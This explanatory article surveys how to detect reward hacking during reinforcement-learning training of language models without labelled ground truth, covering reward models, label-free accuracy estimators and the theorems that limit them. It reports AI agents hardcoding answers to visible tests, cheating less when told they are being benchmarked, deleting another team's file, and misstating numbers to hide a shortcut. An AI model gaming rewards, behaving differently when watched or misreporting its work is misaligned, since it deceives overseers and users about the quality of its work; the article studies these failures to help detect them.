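# Detecting reward hacking during training without a ground-truth oracle

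## What is reward hacking, and what would it mean to detect it without an oracle?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises the score it is trained to maximise without doing the intended task any better, and sometimes while doing it worse. Some researchers call it specification gaming. The standard example is a boat race, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made well known. The designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly, but the agent also earned points for hitting green blocks along the way. Those points made it optimal to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020).

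Anyone who watches a clip of the boat can tell what has gone wrong. Reward hacking is much harder to spot in language models. An expert may need an hour to find the flaw in a proof or a software patch, and a training run can produce millions of responses. Engineers who monitor deployed machine-learning models also have little ground truth, so they have developed statistics that estimate a model's error from unlabelled data. Some of these statistics might reveal reward hacking during training, but judging which ones could requires some detail about the training itself.

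### The training loop

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For any prompt x, it therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, which in reinforcement learning is called the policy, written π. In each training cycle, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, often several per prompt, and an evaluator gives each response a number, the proxy reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy generates the responses for the next cycle.

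Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual objective, which in plain notation is

maximise  E[r_proxy(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At ten nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than it was before training. The constant β sets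 how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, which limits both learning and hacking, while a small β permits both.

The proxy reward can come from a reward model, a judge or a verifier. A reward model is a network that learns to score responses from human preferences. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and the network adjusts its scores to fit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the standard training loss, named after Bradley and Terry:

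loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, R is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding five points to every score for a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a response that scores 3.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.4 on another.

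A judge is a language model instructed to score responses, often against a rubric. It is cheaper than human annotation, but Wang and colleagues point out that the policy then optimises against the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. A verifier is a program, such as a test suite for code or an answer checker for mathematics. Verifiers remove subjective grading, but Liu and colleagues note that they typically need problems with known answers, and many check only the end result of a long chain of reasoning.

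All three stand in for the true reward, the quality the designers want. An oracle is any source that reliably reports the true reward. A panel of experts with unlimited time might serve as an oracle, but no developer can consult one at every training step.

### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies such that moving from the first to the second raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable on that set.

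This condition is hard to meet because a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher average score. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.8 and 1, which preserves their order. A policy that gives the worst response half the time and the best response half the time averages 0.5 on both scales. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 0.8 from the reward model but only 0.2 in true reward. Always giving the best response would still earn the highest score, but a policy that can't yet do that reliably can raise its score by giving the middle response instead.

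Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that don't rank every policy identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist over deterministic policies or a finite set of policies. The stochastic result is more relevant to language models, because they sample their responses and can shift the probabilities by tiny amounts. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but whether the optimiser finds such a change in a given training run is an empirical question.

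In a run that goes wrong, the true and proxy rewards usually rise together at first. Then the true reward levels off or falls while the proxy keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the laboratory, using a large reward model to stand in for true quality. According to Wang and colleagues, the rewards diverge because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator relies on superficial correlates of quality such as length or an authoritative tone. The training step at which hacking begins is its onset. Engineers watching the run see only the proxy curve, which may look the same before and after the onset.

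The formal definition requires the true reward to fall. In practice, flat true reward also counts if scores keep rising, because a week-long training run that raises scores without improving the work has also failed.

The simplest example is a programming task with five visible tests. The policy can write a function that recognises the five test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The verifier reports a full pass, but the function fails on a sixth input. Fully trained models take such shortcuts unprompted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no teammate's submission to copy, 33% of the agents cheated.

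Reward hacking is less clear-cut when a judge assigns the score. For example, a judge might score answers to medical questions against a rubric for thoroughness and use of evidence, but be unable to look up the citations. A policy that writes long, confident answers citing invented trials can then score as well as one that cites real trials. Wang and colleagues treat this as a kind of compression, in which the evaluator maps many different behaviours to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can be rated equally.

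### How common it is, and why nobody can simply look

Reward hacking rates vary widely across current frontier models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety benchmarks, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same benchmark.

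Gray Swan's figures include more than gaming a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. The low figures should also be read with some caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was a quick test in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. All of these figures come from finished models, so they do not show when in training the behaviour began.

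*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) observes that detection typically relies on human inspection or model judges, and that both can be unreliable. For example, peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and thought the marks were caused by bugs in the grader. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid what the solution was doing.

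Developers also can't rely on models to report their own cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models on cybersecurity tasks.

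Efroni gets around the problem by planting detectable loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can determine with certainty when an agent has used one. These environments are valuable for testing detectors because they provide an oracle for the planted loopholes, but they provide none for the unplanted loopholes that take researchers by surprise. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers discovered most known cases in frontier systems only after the fact.

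### Monitoring a model when the labels are missing

Missing labels are a long-standing problem in commercial machine learning. For example, a bank may use a classifier to predict which borrowers will default. The bank gets the label, whether the borrower did default, two years after the prediction, and it never gets one for applicants it turned away. Meanwhile, the data may drift from what the classifier was trained on.

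Statisticians distinguish several kinds of drift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, more young people apply for loans, but a young applicant with a given income is as risky as before. Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes but the inputs associated with each outcome do not, as when defaults become twice as frequent but defaulters have the same profile. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as when a recession makes previously safe applicants risky. Concept shift is the hardest to handle without labels, because the applications may look exactly like last year's while the classifier's accuracy falls sharply. The impossibility results for label-free estimation rest on this possibility.

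A label-free estimator uses unlabelled data to estimate a model's error. Most such estimators belong to one of three families. Confidence-based estimators use the model's confidence in its outputs, for example by averaging its stated probabilities of being correct to estimate its accuracy. Distributional estimators measure how far the new data lie from a reference sample and treat a large distance as a warning. Disagreement-based estimators run several models on the same data and use their rate of disagreement as a guide to their error rate.

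Reward hacking fits this scheme once the evaluator takes the place of the bank's classifier.

| Monitoring a deployed classifier | Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The deployed classifier | The reward model (or judge, or verifier) |
| Incoming data | The policy's current responses |
| Reference data | Responses from the reference policy, or the reward model's training data |
| The missing label | The true quality of a response |
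| Accuracy | Agreement between proxy reward and true reward |
| Events in the outside world shift the data | The policy's own training shifts the data |

The evaluator's error is the one that matters here, even though the policy is the model that misbehaves. A convenient measure of agreement is the share of response pairs, both answering the same prompt, that the proxy and the true reward rank in the same order. Random guessing would give 50%. This share must be measured on the responses the policy writes now, because a reward model may agree with people on three quarters of the pairs in its original test set and do far worse on text from two thousand training steps later. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models generalise poorly when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes.

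Whether reward hacking is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the observer can see. To an observer who could see everything about a response, it would be covariate shift, because the responses change while the designers' standard of quality does not. Evaluators usually see less. An answer checker, for example, reads only the final line of a solution. Before training, a correct final line may have come mostly from sound reasoning, and after training it may come mostly from lucky shortcuts. For the checker, this is concept shift, because the same input now corresponds to a different quality of response. An estimator's chance of detecting reward hacking therefore depends heavily on what it reads. A statistic computed from the full response, or from the network's internal activity, may reveal a change that the evaluator's own input does not contain.

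The last row of the table shows the largest difference between the two settings. A recession does not select for applicants whom the bank's classifier misjudges, but an optimiser in effect comes close to selecting for the evaluator's errors. It makes high-scoring responses more frequent, including those that the evaluator overrates. The resulting change in the data is called policy-induced shift, and methods that work for the bank may fail under it.

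### What a detector is for

Researchers use "detection" for tasks that need different evidence. One is to decide whether a particular response is a hack, which would let a developer discard it or withhold its reward. Another is to decide whether hacking has begun in a training run, which requires an alarm close to the onset but doesn't identify the responses responsible. A third is to decide whether the reward is still valid on current outputs, meaning that higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better.

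A detector can be poor at filtering single responses but still useful as an alarm for the whole training run. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, and that 100 responses in a batch of 10,000 are hacks. It flags 585 responses, of which 90 are hacks and 495 are honest, so it is close to useless as a filter. It might do rather well as an alarm, since an honest batch would yield about 500 flags, and 85 more is nearly four times the standard deviation expected by chance if responses were independent. This comparison assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5% while the policy changes.

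The validity of the reward also doesn't determine whether the policy is hacking it. A reward model may stop distinguishing good responses from bad ones before the policy exploits that failure, in which case the reward is invalid but no hack has occurred yet. A reward can also be sound on nearly all of the policy's outputs and still have one loophole, which the policy has exploited in a few responses.

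Reward hacking and successful learning both change a policy's outputs, so detecting a change doesn't show which one has occurred. For example, a policy might at first answer competition problems in three lines, mostly by guessing, and a thousand training steps later write two pages, try several approaches and check its result. Its responses would be many times longer, its KL divergence from the reference policy would have grown, and the reward model would be scoring text unlike anything in its training data, but the policy's answers would also be right far more often. A second policy that had only learned to pad its guesses with two pages of plausible algebra could produce the same readings on all three measures. A useful label-free estimator has to distinguish these two policies without anyone checking the answers.

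## Can any signal computed without labels be trusted in general?

No label-free signal works for every kind of shift. Each one depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, and that assumption can't be checked with unlabelled data alone. One theorem proves this for a classifier's accuracy and another for the scores of a panel of judges.

### The same data with two different accuracies

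*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when a classifier's accuracy after a distribution shift can be determined from labelled data from before the shift (the source) and unlabelled data from after it (the target). It assumes perfect knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the distribution of inputs in the target, so only the probability of each label given the input in the target, p_t(y | x), is unknown. The paper proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves a single possible p_t(y | x).

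For example, a classifier might receive two kinds of input, a and b, and predict 1 on a and 0 on b. In the source distribution, a and b are equally common, and the true label is 1 for 90% of the a's and 30% of the b's. The classifier is therefore right on 90% of the a's and 70% of the b's, or 80% overall. In the target distribution, the share of a's rises to 62.5%.

Under covariate shift, a's and b's are each as likely to have label 1 as before. Accuracy rises to 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.7 = 82.5%.

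Under label shift, the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. In the source, a's made up 75% of inputs with label 1 and 12.5% of those with label 0. For a's to reach 62.5% of the target, label 1 must have risen from 60% of cases to 80%, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625. The classifier gets 75% of label-1 cases and 87.5% of label-0 cases right, so its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 77.5%.

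The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so we can't even tell from them whether accuracy went up or down. If any kind of shift is possible, the data are consistent with every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The general proof is similar. If two versions of p_t(y | x) fit the same observations, some classifier has a different error under each, and no calculation from those observations can give the correct error for both.

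In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity arises between a policy that has learned to reason at length and one that has learned to pad its guesses. If a stands for a long answer and label 1 for a correct one, both policies produce more a's, but the old 90% figure can still hold only for the first. We can't tell which policy is being trained by counting long answers.

Collecting more unlabelled responses doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels when uncertain. Without some link between source and target, extra unlabelled data give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but leave the labels as uncertain as before.

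### The same scores with different qualities

Using several judges might seem to avoid the problem, because one judge can check another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showed that it doesn't. They write the score that judge j gives to response y on prompt x as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the true quality. The offset b_j is the judge's leniency on that prompt. It is the same for every response, so it never changes which one wins. The error e_j varies with the response and averages zero over the prompt's candidate responses.

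Now take any function h(x, y) that also averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j

The new errors still average zero, so the altered account satisfies the same model and gives exactly the same scores. That completes the proof.

Suppose three judges score two equally likely responses, and all three give the first +2 and the second −2. With the offsets set to zero, the scores fit each of these accounts:

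| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Score from all three judges | +2 | −2 |
| The judges are right | quality +2, error 0 | quality −2, error 0 |
| The responses are equally good | quality 0, error +2 | quality 0, error −2 |
| The ranking is backwards | quality −2, error +4 | quality +2, error −4 |

The judges agree perfectly in every row. A hundred more judges with the same error would agree too, and any statistic computed from their scores alone would be the same. Disagreement is more informative. If two judges give different verdicts on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, builds alarms from such constraints and points out that complete agreement, by contrast, doesn't rule out any accuracy.

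This second theorem does not apply to estimators that use the text of a response or a network's internal activity in addition to scores. The first theorem still applies, because the relation between those inputs and true quality can also change.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying shared error requires either a structural assumption or an external anchor, meaning a separate measure of quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural assumption. For continuous scores, it assumes by default that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share, and it treats weaker shared patterns as biases, such as a preference for long answers. Its methods reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Those benchmarks were fixed, but in a training run, an exploit that every judge rewards could become the strongest shared pattern, and the method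 would then count it as quality.

Anchors have a similar weakness, because they may share the judges' bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, derived a way to measure this contamination from two or more judges and two or more anchors, provided that all the shared error comes from a single source. The method cannot distinguish a bias that affects every judge and anchor equally from quality. In a preliminary check of the model on two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, both panels failed. Choosing an anchor is also difficult. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

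### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that a label-free signal must fail on a particular shift. After proving that no method works everywhere, Garg and colleagues introduced an estimator that counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold. On most of their benchmarks, its estimates came within 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points of the true accuracy. Its errors were larger, often above 10 points, when the target contained subpopulations missing from the source.

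A natural assumption to try for reward models is covariate shift, which means that human preferences stay fixed while the policy's responses move away from those that people labelled. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this assumption and weights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the reference policy was. Developers can calculate these weights exactly because they have both policies. Retraining the reward model with these weights required no new labels and led to better policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

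The same weights could in principle estimate the reward model's accuracy on current responses, but they become less reliable as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues derive an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. At a KL divergence of ten nats, the weight for a typical pair of the current policy's responses is nearly half a billion, the square of the 22,000 for a single response. A preference dataset of 100,000 pairs would probably contain no such pair, so the estimate would rest on almost no relevant labels even if the assumption were entirely correct.

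### What each family assumes

Each of the three families of label-free estimators relies on one assumption, and whether it can detect reward hacking depends largely on whether that assumption holds during optimisation.

Confidence-based estimators assume that the judge stays calibrated when the distribution of responses shifts. If a calibrated judge gives a batch of responses an average probability of 80% of being correct, then about 80% of them are correct, so accuracy can be estimated without labels. Optimisation can break this calibration without lowering the judge's confidence. Among responses that a calibrated judge rates 90% likely to be correct, about one in ten is wrong. If training makes that kind of wrong response more frequent, half of the responses rated at 90% could be wrong.

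Calibration has held up in at least one short run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a judge on 1,024 labelled mathematics answers and used its probabilities to train a small model for 100 steps. On that model's answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.074 on average, about half the gap for a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. When they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became over-confident, giving an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. They saw no reward hacking in the main run, so that run doesn't show whether calibration would hold up if hacking occurred.

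An estimator could use the policy's confidence instead of the judge's, but training changes that as well. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiers makes language models more confident and worsens their existing over-confidence.

Distributional estimators assume that hacked outputs are unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives evidence for this. In the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, hacked responses lay much further from the reference policy's responses than normal ones did. But this distance can distinguish hacking from legitimate improvement only if improved responses stay close to the reference policy's, which is doubtful when a policy learns to reason at length.

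Hacks can also be close to the reference data. If the reference policy flattered the user in 5% of its answers, a policy that does so in 60% still produces answers that are individually ordinary. The KL penalty makes detection harder because it discourages distant hacks, so the optimiser tends to find nearby ones.

Even the average distance can stay small while the reward becomes meaningless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy, yet be no better than it. Suppose the reward model overrates one odd response by 10,000 points, and training raises that response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average proxy reward rises by about ten points, but the KL divergence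 is only about 0.006 nats.

Disagreement-based estimators assume that errors differ between models. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that if classifiers err independently, their predictions alone are enough to estimate their accuracies, with an error that approaches zero as the data grow.

The accuracies of three judges can be calculated without labels from how often each pair agrees, provided that each judge beats chance and is equally accurate on good and bad responses, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, two judges with accuracies p and q have an agreement rate a that satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of responses, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the only accuracies that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%.

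Language models don't err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better judges may not be more independent. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

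Optimisation makes the dependence worse, because a response that all the judges wrongly accept gets a higher reward than one that only a single judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the policy in the three-judge example uses an exploit that all three accept in 20% of its responses. The judges' true accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%. But they agree on every exploit, so their agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%, and the same calculation now puts their accuracies at about 91%, 85% and 78%.

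## Do confidence scores fall when the reward is being gamed?

A confidence-based estimator needs only one model and its outputs, so it would be the easiest warning signal to add to a training run. On deployed classifiers, simple versions often estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points. On reward models, the same estimates tend to move in the wrong direction, because training the policy raises the scores used to calculate confidence. Confidence can also be measured from the policy itself, and one method that does this has tracked quality closely in a handful of runs.

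### Three estimators for deployed classifiers

A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

The simplest estimator, average confidence, uses the model's mean confidence on the unlabelled data as its accuracy. Most neural networks are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so the estimate is usually too high.

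Difference of confidences removes part of this error by assuming that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence on labelled source data, and its average confidence drops to 79% on new data. Using average confidence as the estimate gives a new accuracy of 79%. Difference of confidences subtracts the nine-point drop from 80% and gives 71%. The eight points of overconfidence cancel out if they are the same on both datasets.

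In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared these estimators with several measures of the distance between datasets, using 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For difference of confidences and the distance measures, they fitted a linear regression on labelled, artificially corrupted images to predict the loss of accuracy. They then tested the predictions on other corruptions, on natural variations such as video frames and sketches, and on ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs chosen to fool a classifier. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points.

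| Estimator | Natural variations | Other corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

None of the distance measures beat average confidence on the natural variations, though one tied with difference of confidences on the corruptions. A method that does well on artificial shifts may therefore do badly on natural ones.

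ImageNet-A is the closest of these tests to reward hacking, because people chose its images for being misclassified, much as an optimiser selects responses that an evaluator misjudges. Every estimator also did worst on it. Fitting the regression on natural variations instead of corruptions reduced the difference-of-confidences estimator's error to 29.3 points, still too large to be of much use.

Average thresholded confidence, the estimator from Garg and colleagues, counts the predictions that fall below a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence scores. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 labelled source examples wrong, an error of 20%. The threshold is set so that 20% of the source examples fall below it, say at 0.62. If 350 of 1,000 new examples fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 35%. On natural variants of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues report that the version using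 entropy as its confidence score misestimates accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, against about 6 points for each of the two older estimators.

The threshold separates right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly. Of the 200 source examples below it, 120 might be wrong and 80 right, which would leave another 80 errors above it. The number of examples below the threshold still equals the number of errors, because the 80 high-confidence errors offset the 80 low-confidence correct answers. On new data, the two numbers match only while those two groups remain equal in size. Garg and colleagues proved that, in a toy model with one reliable and one misleading feature, the estimate remains accurate when the misleading feature becomes more or less misleading. But the estimate can be too high when the range of the reliable feature shrinks. Reward hacking would upset the balance more directly,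 by adding high-confidence errors without adding low-confidence correct answers.

### Overconfidence, class imbalance and their repairs

Part of the overconfidence comes from softmax, which exponentiates the logits and so magnifies any error in them. With two labels whose logits are 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 73%. If an error adds 3 to the first logit, the probability rises to 98%. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exponential of a logit q with 1 + q + q²/2 when a check on the whole dataset suggests poor calibration. In the example, this gives 71% before the error and 93% after it. The change helped the paper's estimator outperform 11 others across 12 benchmarks, but an inflated logit still inflates the confidence.

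If 95% of the training images show harmless moles and 5% show melanomas, this class imbalance tends to make a classifier overconfident when it predicts a mole and underconfident when it predicts a melanoma. Applying a single correction to all the scores can make the average confidence right while leaving it wrong for each group, and the average becomes wrong again when the mix of cases changes.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Across three image-classification tasks and 197 shifts, separate thresholds reduced the mean error of average thresholded confidence from 4.38 to 3.50 points. An ensemble of corrected estimators had an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. The gains were less impressive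 when the mix of cases changed severely. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections lowered the mean error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

All of MOVAL's tests used images, and most of the shifts came from changes in how the images were taken or processed. Li and colleagues warn that the corrections may not transfer if the relation between confidence and correctness changes qualitatively, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample in that case. Reward hacking can change that relation. A developer could apply MOVAL's idea by calibrating a reward model separately for categories such as short answers, long answers and answers with citations. But if the original preference data contained no invented citations, the developer would have no examples from which to fit a correction for them.

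### What a reward model's confidence measures

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives a probability for a pair of responses:

P(first response is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

A single score has no confidence value of its own, because only differences between scores are meaningful. To monitor a training run, a developer therefore has to compare each response with another. The obvious choice is a response from the reference policy to the same prompt.

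Suppose early in training the policy's responses typically score 1 point more than the reference responses. The reward model's confidence that they are better is σ(1), or 0.73. The policy then learns to write long lists of warnings, which the reward model overrates. The margin grows to 4 points, and the confidence rises to σ(4), or 0.98.

Every estimator from the previous pages now gives a higher accuracy for the reward model. Average confidence rises from 73% to 98%. If the reward model was right on 70% of its labelled pairs, with an average confidence of 73%, difference of confidences gives an accuracy estimate of 95%. Average thresholded confidence also rises, because fewer pairs fall below the threshold. Yet if people would prefer the reference response in each of these pairs, the reward model's true accuracy is zero. With the repair from *MANO* applied to the margin, the estimate would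 still rise, though by less, from 71% to 93%.

The estimators fail here because confidence is a function of the margin, and the average margin is the policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's. Once most of the policy's responses outscore the reference responses, further increases in the proxy reward tend to raise confidence, whether the policy has learned to reason or to pad its responses. Confidence therefore adds almost no information beyond the reward curve, which engineers already have.

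Comparing two responses from the current policy gives the opposite result, a fall in confidence. If both use the exploit and score 9.1 and 9.0, the confidence is σ(0.1), or 52%. But this fall alone doesn't show that the reward is being gamed, because a policy that has learned to solve a problem reliably also produces pairs of correct answers with nearly equal scores.

Other evaluators are no better. The classifier estimators can be applied directly to a judge's probability of correctness, but they inherit any overconfidence in the judge that training exposes. A test suite returns only a pass or a fail, so it has no confidence score.

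### Calibrated uncertainty on fixed data

Some reward models attach an uncertainty to each score, such as the spread of scores from several small networks trained on top of one language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such designs. Each produces a score r and an uncertainty u. The intervals r ± βu for two responses, where β is a chosen constant, give upper and lower bounds on the probability that one is better than the other. In principle, an unfamiliar hacked response could get a high score with a wide interval, a combination the Bradley–Terry probability alone can't express.

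The lack of a fixed zero point for reward scores is also a problem here. Two scoring networks can give the same result for every comparison even if one scores every response ten points higher. The spread between their scores would then suggest a large uncertainty that doesn't exist. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that keeps the scores centred near zero.

The main calibration results come from reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with known preferences. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping predictions by their stated probability and comparing each group's average with the observed frequency. The error was below 0.1 for all four designs, so stated probabilities were off by less than ten percentage points on average. Errors for the bounds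 were below 0.01, but the measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency lies outside it, so very wide intervals would score perfectly.

Smaller models gave many probabilities close to 50%, and they were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence. Designs that kept the underlying language model frozen worked much better when they started from a model already tuned to score responses.

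*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to study uncertainty estimates without the complications of a training run, so its results don't include responses from a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise the score. A calibration error that is below 0.1 on RewardBench could be far larger on those responses, for the same reason that the estimators in Guillory and colleagues' experiment did tolerably on sketches but badly on ImageNet-A.

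### The policy's confidence in its own words

The policy's confidence is a separate signal, because it comes from the model that writes the responses. At each token, the policy gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(token) · log p(token)

If the policy gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. The average over all the tokens in a batch of responses is the policy entropy, which many developers already record.

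A sudden fall in entropy might seem to be a sign of hacking, since a policy that has found an exploit will use it again and again. Entropy also falls in ordinary training, however. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that it often drops rapidly when a verifier supplies the reward. Other researchers have even fitted a formula to such runs, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls:

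R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the run. In runs that follow this formula, a drop in entropy goes with better performance.

Some evidence suggests that entropy depends on which problems earned a reward. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy collapses more on problems that a model was rewarded for during training than on new ones. The researchers use this difference to detect whether test questions leaked into the training data. If reward drives the collapse, an exploit that reliably earns reward should produce it just as a correct method does. Low entropy means that a model finds its own continuations predictable, "not that they are right" (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026).

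*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that the probability of a whole response, the entropy of its tokens and the confidence a model states in words measure different things and may rank responses differently. A developer who tracks several of these measures may see one rise while another falls.

### What happens when confidence is the reward

Some researchers have trained models to be more confident, without an answer key or reward model. These experiments directly test confidence as a signal, because raising it should keep improving the model if it remained a good guide to quality.

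Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained small language models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three versions of this reward. The first rewarded low entropy at each token, the second high probability for the whole response, and the third, called self-certainty, next-token distributions far from uniform. For most models, accuracy rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. A model with extensive mathematical training kept improving.

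The early gains were mostly cosmetic. The table shows what happened to one model with 3 billion parameters on about 500 test problems.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

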